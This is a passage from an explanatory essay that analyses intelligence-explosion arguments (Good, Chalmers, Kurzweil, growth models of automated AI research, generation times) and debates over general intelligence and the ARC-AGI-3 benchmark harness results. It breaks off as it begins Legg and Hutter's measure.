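Kapor's *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) requires the computer to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil has also been strict about the test. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed a Turing test in 2014, he posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and found it lacking. He expects a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passes.

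Because the judges may ask about anything, a long test mainly tests a machine's weakest abilities. Within two hours, they would identify a machine that writes superb essays but loses track of a simple story. A machine also has to hide some of its strongest abilities. Kurzweil points out that one that solved any mathematical problem instantly would fail. He expects that by the time a machine passes, its abilities will be "far beyond the best humans in most fields".

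That is a higher standard than the phrase "human-level" suggests. The machine's weakest abilities would be at about human level, and most of the others would exceed those of the best experts. It would count as a superhuman general intelligence if the standard is the best people, but it might not meet Vinge's 2010 standard, which requires it to surpass people in every dimension.

However, a text conversation cannot properly test musical talent or physical movement through the world, both of which Kurzweil included in human-level ability in 2005. In the Science Friday interview, he gave 2029 as the date both for passing the Turing test and for a computer that "can do anything a human can do". A machine could win him the bet without meeting the second description if, for example, it could not control a robot well enough to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

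Forecasts have moved much closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus forecast on the site Metaculus was also 2029. It later moved as early as 2026, and he joked that this put him among the slow forecasters. In June 2024 he kept his predictions for both 2029 and 2045, though he thought a machine would probably pass the Turing test sooner. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

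### A total shared between people and machines

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that once a computer reaches human-level intelligence, "it will necessarily soar past it". His main reason is that machines can copy what they learn. A person who has learned French cannot transfer that knowledge to a friend, who must also study for years. But after one of Kurzweil's companies spent years training a computer to recognise speech, any other computer could load the result in seconds.

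Up to this point, the scenario resembles Good's, with machines pulling ahead of people. Kurzweil then expects people to catch up by connecting themselves to the machines. He told Science Friday that people already use their phones to extend their thinking, but that phones are "a little slow". With a direct link, the answer would appear as a thought. Kurzweil says AI will then extend people rather than compete with them.

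Kurzweil's plan involves general AI in two ways. He expects superhuman AI to help engineers build the brain links, though the plan may not require it, since narrower tools for surgery and chip design might conceivably do the job. He also intends the links to expand people's thinking in general, so the computers in the cloud must be able to do most of what a neocortex does. If they offered only search and arithmetic, the links would just make a phone's functions more convenient to use.

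The scenario therefore requires general AI of at least human level as an intermediate stage. The superhuman intelligence of 2045 is the combined intelligence of people and machines, so the scenario does not require a separate being superior to everyone.

The human share of that total would be small. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a connected mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part from the start, which leaves the brain with less than 0.1%. By 2045 its share would be below one part in a million. His 2005 figures imply an even larger gap, since ten billion people who shared one year's computers equally would each receive a billion times the capacity of their own brain. Kurzweil maintains that this will still be a human civilisation, but a sceptic could call it a civilisation of machines with people attached. Comparing amounts of computation cannot settle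 which description is right.

The count also includes every computer, whether or not it is connected to anyone's brain. Kurzweil expects some reluctance to accept the link, and compares it to people's past doubts that they would carry phones everywhere. If the machines arrived on schedule but most people kept refusing the link, the world could still have its 10^35 calculations per second in 2045, and progress could still be too fast for an unenhanced person to follow. The singularity would then have happened by his 2005 account, but by his 2024 definition it would have happened only to the people who accepted the link.

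## The view that skill at improving AI is enough

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, but his argument relies on only one of them, the design of machines. The ability to write better novels than any novelist, for example, would not help a machine design its successor faster. Runaway progress might therefore start with a machine that is skilled only at designing machines, long before anyone builds the machine Kurzweil expects, which could converse convincingly about any subject.

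### Good's argument with one skill

Without the unused activities, the argument is shorter:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That machine can design another that is better still at designing AI.
3. The process repeats, and skill at designing AI rises far above the human level.

This version assumes less than Good's, because the loop can begin once engineers build a machine that surpasses them at improving AI, the field they know best, even if it doesn't surpass the best novelist, lawyer or physician.

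The shorter argument also proves less, because it shows only that machines would be far better than people at designing AI. Such a machine might be unable to develop a vaccine, in which case it would not be the last invention people needed to make.

A defender can answer that designers often build machines that can do things the designers cannot. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten the world chess champion themselves. A machine that was good only at designing AI might build one with much wider abilities, and the loop could then produce a superhuman general intelligence without needing one to start. Chalmers mentions evolution as a possible indirect example of less intelligent systems producing more intelligent ones, but evolution took billions of years, so it gives little reason to expect the loop to be fast.

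The shorter argument also avoids one objection to Good's. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that gains in intelligence bring comparable gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. It could fail because more intelligent systems "need not be better designers". This objection mostly does not apply if the quantity that grows is design skill itself. Returns could still diminish, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, however skilled the designer.

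### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers developed a version of this argument in 2010 under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He wanted an argument that would hold even if there were no single measure of intelligence, so he replaced intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more G can create systems with still more. H is some other capacity that we care about, such as the ability to do science. In Good's argument, intelligence fills both roles. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

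His argument has two premises:

- **G amplifies itself, starting from us.** People can create a system with more G than they have. In the line of systems that follows, any gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the G of the best system that the new one can create.
- **H follows G, at least loosely.** A large enough increase in G is sufficient to reach any given level of H.

If both premises are true, G and H will rise far beyond human levels unless something stops these systems from using their abilities. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and his list includes disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention.

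The argument depends mostly on the first premise, because that premise is enough by itself to produce runaway growth in G. Suppose that people build a machine 10% better at programming than they are. By the premise, each generation improves on the last by at least 10%, so the 49th machine is more than 100 times better at programming than its human makers. Chalmers points out that the premise only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to get far enough. But the premise now includes the proportionality thesis. The thesis is more definite when it is about programming instead of intelligence, but that does not show that the gains will continue.

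Whether the explosion matters outside programming depends on the second premise, which requires less than it may seem to. Suppose scientific ability rises by one step each time programming ability doubles. A thousandfold gain in programming ability then raises scientific ability by only about ten steps, but the premise is still true because enough further doublings would raise it to any level. The premise would be false if scientific ability levelled off however good the programming became.

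Chalmers then weakens the premise further, so that G need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. For example, he does not find it especially plausible that better designers will be happier, but he finds it somewhat more plausible that they will be able to create happy systems. He considers it an open question how far such gains would extend to other fields.

His argument requires superhuman ability only in G. Chalmers also allows that the loop could start with a system whose overall intelligence is far below a person's, provided it can improve itself or design better successors. His theoretical example is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a self-improving program that nobody had implemented when Chalmers wrote.

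Chalmers did not think this was the most likely course. He wrote that people are the clearest case of a system that can create something more intelligent than itself, and that there may be no less intelligent systems that can do so. When he considered limiting an AI's abilities for safety, he noted that the best path to intelligence may be "through general intelligence". The narrow route is possible in his account, but he gives no positive evidence that anyone could build the machine that would start it.

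### The growth equation

Economists have a model that breaks Chalmers's first premise into quantities that researchers can try to estimate. Charles Jones introduced its central equation in 1995 to describe how research produces technology, and later authors have applied it to AI software:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computation. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The two exponents represent two familiar problems in research:

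- **λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, some of them duplicate each other's work or lose time coordinating.
- **β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.** If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage improvement per year once the software is twice as efficient.

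With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall as the software improves, because researchers make the easy improvements first and then need longer for each doubling. Growth can continue at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

The feedback begins when AI does the research. If C is the fixed amount of computing power available for running AI researchers, then the labour they supply is

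L = C × A

because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Putting C × A in place of L, and collecting the constants into k, gives

dA/dt = k A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form of Ord's equation for growth that feeds on itself, with exponent 1 + λ − β. The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. In that case, better software adds research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates.

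Many authors express the same condition with the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort and write as r. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, which usually has a different value but passes 1 at the same point. From here on, r means the ratio. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains the ratio in terms of staff. If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

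Two invented cases show how the threshold works. Let λ be 0.6 in both, and let the first doubling of efficiency take a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | About 0.86 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | About 7% shorter | About 7% longer |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | About 7.5 years | About 14 years |
| Long run | Infinite after about 15 years | Growth keeps slowing |

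The two cases are very different in the long run, but the slower one takes only about twice as long to reach the first thousandfold gain. A loop could transform AI software before slowing down much even if r were slightly below 1, while one with r slightly above 1 could run into a physical limit before its acceleration became dramatic.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports attempts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, to estimate r from the history of software. The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers test each proposed change. Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure research effort, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. Its central estimate of r was 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error of 0.15 does not rule out a value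 above 1.

The median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. But each estimate rested on a single estimated growth rate, and none was clearly different from 1. Epoch AI's median for the whole US economy was only 0.25, so software looks unusually favourable for this kind of loop.

These figures may make the loop look stronger than it would be. In the equation, thinking is the only input to research, but AI researchers also run experiments, which use computing power. Unless better software greatly reduces the computing power those experiments need, a growing population of AI researchers will have to share the same chips. Hardware and software have also improved together, perhaps because faster machines let people try more complex ideas. Epoch AI concluded that its estimates allow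 for runaway growth from software alone but are not strong evidence for it.

### How broad a skill AI research is

The substitution L = C × A makes a large unstated assumption, that AI labour can replace human labour in all of AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this assumption explicit in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with AI systems that have fully automated AI research and ask whether progress would speed up with the stock of chips held fixed. They concentrate on estimating r and conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also models the initial speed-up from automating the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

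A system that automates all AI research is narrower than Good's ultraintelligent machine but much broader than Deep Blue. Ord lists several jobs AI has already done in AI research, such as finding better ways to train neural networks, designing a faster way to multiply matrices, helping to write code and running experiments. A specialised tool could do any one of these. To do all of the research, a system must also choose which experiments to run with limited computing time, notice when an exciting result comes from a bug, and learn a new branch of mathematics if the work requires it.

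An AI that improves other AIs must also be able to tell whether a new AI is better than the old one. This is easy if the new AI plays chess, because the better engine wins more games. If it writes legal advice and answers medical questions, somebody has to judge what it writes. Laboratories can use automatic tests for some of this and human graders for the rest, but an AI that relied on human graders would not have automated the research completely. A system that can improve general AI without human help may therefore need a good deal of general judgement.

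Eth and Davidson's starting point, a system that could replace the entire research staff of an AI company, could still lack many human abilities. It would not have to comfort a child or cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Its range of abilities would resemble that of a versatile scientist with expert colleagues in every part of one industry. It is not a general intelligence if "general" means capable of every intellectual activity, but many people would call it general without hesitation.

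A defender of the narrow view could restrict the machine's task further, to making an AI run on less computation without doing worse on a fixed set of tests. Software can measure success at this automatically, so the machine would need much less judgement. But if the AI could not do research in the first place, making it more efficient would not add any researchers. Someone would still have to supply an AI that could do the rest of the work.

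Attempts to model a loop in which people keep some of the work start from weaker assumptions than Eth and Davidson's model. But Eth and Davidson's model has an advantage over Good's comparison of a machine with individual people, because its growth equation uses total research labour. It therefore allows for both a machine that equals one engineer and a million copies that together do more work than a company.

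### More researchers or more intelligent ones

Ord objects that this model does not describe an intelligence explosion. Because A stands for efficiency, he calls the process an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. If a company's chips could run 10,000 AI researchers, ten doublings of efficiency would let the same chips run about ten million. None would be more intelligent than the original 10,000. The company could instead run fewer copies at higher speed, which would come close to Vinge's weak superhumanity.

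The model partly supports the view that skill at improving AI is enough. It shows that progress could accelerate without any system becoming more intelligent than the first AI researchers, so the loop does not require Good's ever more brilliant designers. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because at every stage the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. The modelling does not yet cover how this second kind of growth would behave, which Ord calls "an important gap".

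Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Adding a thousand more students does not help much if none of them would ever have the idea that is needed.

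The objection is strongest against a loop that begins with mediocre AI researchers and relies on having many of them to compensate. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by requiring more ability at the start. Their AI can do the whole job, so some of its copies should be able to do what the best human researchers do. Even then, an idea beyond the best copy's ability might remain out of reach however many copies there were, and the equation has no term for that limit.

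### Solomonoff's example and the generation time

Each pass through the loop takes time, whichever quantity grows. The growth equation ignores this by treating improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately sped up the search for the next. In a real loop, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord compares this with feedback from a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. Listeners barely notice these steps, but one step in AI research may last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time.

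The oldest and simplest model of this kind comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined AI taking over the research that makes computers faster. The AI runs on those same computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 illustration:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each further doubling takes half the time remaining before the end of year four. After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times faster than at the start, and less than a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are about a million times faster, and two minutes remain. Infinitely many doublings fit into those two minutes, so in the model the computers' speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

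Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, however fast the designers think. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, and so does every doubling after it.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum |
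|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1 day before year 4 | 1,024 times | 64 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 times |
| 5 years | The model gives no value | 262,144 times |

With the minimum in place, nothing special happens at year four. The computers keep doubling once a month, which is exponential growth, though extremely fast at a factor of 4,096 a year. A minimum of one day or one second would also remove the infinity. The curve would follow Solomonoff's for longer and then become a steeper exponential.

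Ord proves a general version of this result. A model that improves in steps has a finite-time singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times of all the steps, added together, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the steps, added together, grow without limit.

Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that every step takes a month and squares the system's capability. If capability starts at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten months it is a number with 309 digits. This growth is much faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite after any number of months. By contrast, a system that gains one unit of capability per step will reach infinity if its steps shorten as Solomonoff's do.

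The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If the steps take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their total still grows without limit. About 12,000 steps fit into the first ten years, and infinitely many never happen by any date. If the steps instead take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many take only about 1.64 years in total, and a singularity is possible.

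Ord warns against confusing the generation time with the doubling time, which falls whenever each step brings a larger gain. In the example of monthly squaring, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one month. A company that saw its doubling times shrink could wrongly conclude it was approaching a finite-time singularity.

Some minimum generation time seems very likely. Eth and Davidson consider AI that keeps shortening the time needed to train its successor, but according to Ord, they do not suggest that this could go on indefinitely. The loops Ord considers range in length from seconds to decades. Replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign its harness, the software that manages its memory and tools, in seconds.

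The fastest of these loops, in which an AI redesigns only its own harness, also changes the least. Ord expects such an AI to make some gains and then stall, because the model inside stays the same. A machine good at only one quick kind of improvement would probably exhaust it early, and would then have to take on slower work, such as training new models, to keep improving. Breadth of skill therefore affects how long the loop can last as well as whether it can start.

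Ord considers it plausible that growth would go through several phases. AI would first take over more of the research and shorten the generation time, so progress would accelerate. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would continue as a fast exponential, then level off as the software approached its limits. If each generation brought the 10% gain from the earlier example, a hundredfold improvement would take 49 years with one-year generations, but about four years with one-month generations.

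A loop that never comes near a mathematical singularity could still be very disruptive. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

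## The view that intelligence is specialised and that generality is the wrong test

Asking how broad an AI must be assumes that intelligence can be general at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argues that even human intelligence is not general. On this view, evolution made people good at the tasks their survival depended on, and their intelligence seems general to them only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

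People usually call humans general either because an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey and finding a way through a crowd, or because humanity as a whole can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because anyone who defines generality by what humans do will find that humans are general.

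Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are not especially hard to write play far better than he does. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun explains that chess rewards searching a huge tree of possible moves, which people lack the memory and speed to do well.

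The example shows that people play chess at a low level, but the claim was about the range of things they can do. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet a child can learn the rules in an afternoon and play passably within a year. That looks more like evidence for human generality than against it. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is a better example because most people can barely do it. But people have built sonar, so whether echolocation is outside the human range depends on whether tools count.

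### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace general intelligence as their goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns rather than by what it can already do, because testing existing abilities needs a list of tasks that never stops growing.

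They leave "useful" undefined, and speed is also hard to judge because it depends on what is counted. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days. It needed far less time than a person would, but it played far more games than anyone could in a lifetime.

They also expect the best systems to be specialists, and say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. But a system that can learn to beat people at *any* human task must be able to learn both jobs. Even if it becomes a specialist after training, its ability to learn has to be very broad, and many people would call that general intelligence.

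The disagreement is therefore partly about what "general" means, but Goldfeder and colleagues think that calling humans general does harm, because researchers who believe it may aim to imitate humans and neglect useful abilities that no human has.

### Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out general intelligence?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that truly general AI is impossible, and support this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to this theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

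For example, suppose someone flips a coin three times and you must predict the third flip from the first two. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the rule "predict the same as last time" is right for four and wrong for four. Every other rule does equally well, because each pair of opening flips is followed by heads in one sequence and by tails in another.

The result depends on treating all sequences as equally likely. In that case, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next flip. The real world has patterns, so a method that can find many kinds of pattern will do well on many real problems.

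Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his examples is a rule that the mathematician Laplace used for coins of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After a thousand heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. If the coin favours tails, the estimate soon reflects that, and if the coin is fair, the estimate settles near 50%, with very little loss in accuracy. The rule therefore works for more coins than a rule that always gives 73%. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip, while Laplace's rule only gives heads a probability of about a third.

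So one method can be more general than another in a world with patterns, even though neither does better across all conceivable worlds. The theorem rules out a machine that excels at every conceivable problem. But Good, Vinge and Kurzweil compare machines with people in the actual world, so their forecasts don't require such a machine.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is better. A system with a fixed amount of energy or computing power has less of it for each task if it takes on more tasks. They cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that one job. Training a system on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, although Goldfeder and colleagues accept that it can help when the tasks have a common structure.

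This is a good reason to expect the best protein-folding system to be a specialist. However, a system can be superhuman at a task without being the best system at it. A general-purpose AI could lose every game to the strongest chess engine and still beat Magnus Carlsen. It could also outdo human experts in a thousand other fields while losing to a different specialist program in each.

### General and universal intelligence

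Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun's podcast remarks in December 2025, before the article came out, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. The Decoder quotes Hassabis as saying that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains come close to this. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all.

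Goldfeder and colleagues say that people have neither universal nor general intelligence. Universal intelligence, as the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007, means acting well in every computable environment. General intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, means being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that real people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

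Their reply exposes a weakness in Hassabis's argument, because "enough time" can hide an enormous difference in speed. A patient person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a chess engine's calculations. But if the engine examined a million positions a second and the person needed a minute for each, the person would take almost two years to do one second of the engine's work. Knowing that people could do something given enough time therefore tells us little about what they can do in practice.

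But the "tiny sliver" is also less damning than it sounds. Suppose a bank asks each loan applicant eight yes-or-no questions. There are 256 possible sets of answers, and about 10^77 different rules for deciding which of them get a loan. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary. Nobody could memorise more than a tiny fraction of them, but no bank would want to use the rest. We should judge how general human intelligence is by how many of the problems that actually come up people can learn to solve.

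Hassabis and LeCun still disagreed in 2026, by then about the singularity too. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* also reports LeCun's view that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

In November 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He also used the no-free-lunch theorem, but his main argument was that intelligence depends on its setting. An octopus's intelligence is specialised for living as an octopus, and a human brain transplanted into an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Chollet concluded that a brain is only one part of a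 system that includes a body, a culture and its tools, so improving the brain alone would achieve little.

He supported this by observing that people with extremely high IQs do not gain correspondingly great power over the world. He also argued that science has long used its own results to improve itself, yet has advanced only at a steady, linear pace, because each time one part of the system improves, another holds it back. He repeats the bottleneck argument in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that it typically does not become explosive.

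In his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans have walked on the Moon, though evolution did not prepare them for it, and that octopuses have not. He also rejected the inference from people with high IQs, because human brains are all very similar and none is a hundred times larger than normal. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no primate ever could.

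His other main example is AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to surpass what many generations of players had learned about Go, without studying any human games. This is strong evidence that a single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned about a subject. But Go suits such a system unusually well, because the rules are fully known and a practice game takes only computing time, whereas someone developing a drug has to wait for patients to respond.

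Bottlenecks in AI research can be severe without making the result slow or harmless. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and guessed that progress might become only fifty times faster because many experiments would still take time. That would waste 95% of the extra speed but still compress a year of progress into about a week.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has progressed linearly, though he blamed human institutions. But he objected that the world economy also feeds its output back into its own growth, and it has grown exponentially. This counts against Chollet's claim that such systems cannot sustain exponential growth, but ordinary exponential growth is still far from an explosion.

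### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that researchers usually measure intelligence by testing skill at particular tasks, even though developers can give a program as much skill as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a chess program, whose skill may mostly reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

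He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Judging this efficiency requires three further pieces of information:

- **Priors:** what the system knew before it began to learn.
- **Experience:** how much practice or data it received.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** how far the new tasks differ from anything it has practised.

Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after three hands and the other after three thousand. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first looks more intelligent. The comparison is unfair if the first grew up playing a nearly identical game.

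Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to make such comparisons fairer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people acquire very early, such as how objects behave, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle uses a new rule, so memorised answers should not help.

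Accuracy on these puzzles is still a limited measure of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by running cost. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

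The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and compares the number of moves an AI makes with the median for people who completed the same level. Counting moves brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, since each move gives the player a little more experience with the game.

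### One model and two harnesses

When the benchmark was released in March, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to a later revision of ARC Prize's paper on it. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores came from the same model in different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories so that they still fit in the model's working memory. Astra's results depended much more on the harness than on how much reasoning the testers allowed it:

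| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model lost its private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so each turn it had to work out the game again from a list of moves and short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

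TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's 7.8%. But TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. With similar help with its memory in OpenAI's own test, Sol reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. Astra's near-perfect score seems to have needed both a better model and a better memory.

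Whether the adapter is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would do badly too, and nobody would take the result as a measure of their normal intelligence. Preserving a model's memory therefore seems like part of testing the whole system, especially as OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. ARC Prize still believes a future general AI should manage under the Standard conditions, and it now reports both scores.

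Other kinds of help are harder to accept as part of the system. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built a maze-solver for one game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly full marks for Claude Opus 5 in a harness that Strands Agents makes. If engineers design a harness around a particular test, some of the score reflects the engineers' intelligence, just as a chess program's skill reflects its programmers'.

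In the fair comparison, with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. This is good evidence that Astra learns these games efficiently once it starts playing. But the comparison leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it covers only the moves made in the game and not what Astra learned in training, which could have included many similar games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and says it is considering how later tests could measure self-improvement and open-ended invention.

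### Good's argument without "general"

If people are specialised, Good's argument needs very little change. His definition does not use the word "general", and we can restate its condition as surpassing people at every intellectual task they do. Those tasks include designing machines, whether or not the whole set counts as general.

Goldfeder and colleagues' goal would meet the condition, because a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they do can learn to exceed them at AI research. Anyone who thinks such a system is possible therefore accepts most of Good's premises, though not necessarily his assumption that the improvements keep coming. LeCun calls forecasts of human-level AI within a year or two "completely delusional" because he thinks language models are the wrong way to build it. That objection affects the date and the method more than Good's argument.

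Their preference for specialists somewhat supports the narrower view that skill at improving AI is enough. If an AI that predicts protein structures does not need to fold laundry, an AI that designs other AIs does not need to do either. An AI that learns quickly could also pick up the many skills of AI research as it needed them. What it cannot do today would then be a poor guide to how close it is to taking over the research.

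Kurzweil's scenario is more vulnerable to this objection, because he measures machines by how well they pass for people. Chollet criticises the Turing test for leaving the definition of intelligence to unreliable judges, and Goldfeder and colleagues think that progress should not be tied to human performance at all. Developers who took their advice might work on abilities that people lack and never build a machine that could win Kurzweil's bet, even if they were able to.

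For Vinge, human blind spots make it more plausible that a superhuman mind would be hard to understand. A machine might do useful work that people cannot learn to do, so that they could check its results but not follow its reasoning. Such a machine could still be worse than people at writing novels, in which case it would fail Vinge's 2010 standard while producing the barely understandable progress he expected from machines that met it.

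## What would count as general intelligence

A forecast that depends on general intelligence is only as clear as the test for it. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and Turing's test is whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Most other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on performance across a range of tasks. They differ in which tasks they include and how well the system must do them, so an AI that is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others can meet one definition and fail another.

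### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The broadest of these definitions, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, leaves people out altogether. It scores any agent, human or machine, with one formula:

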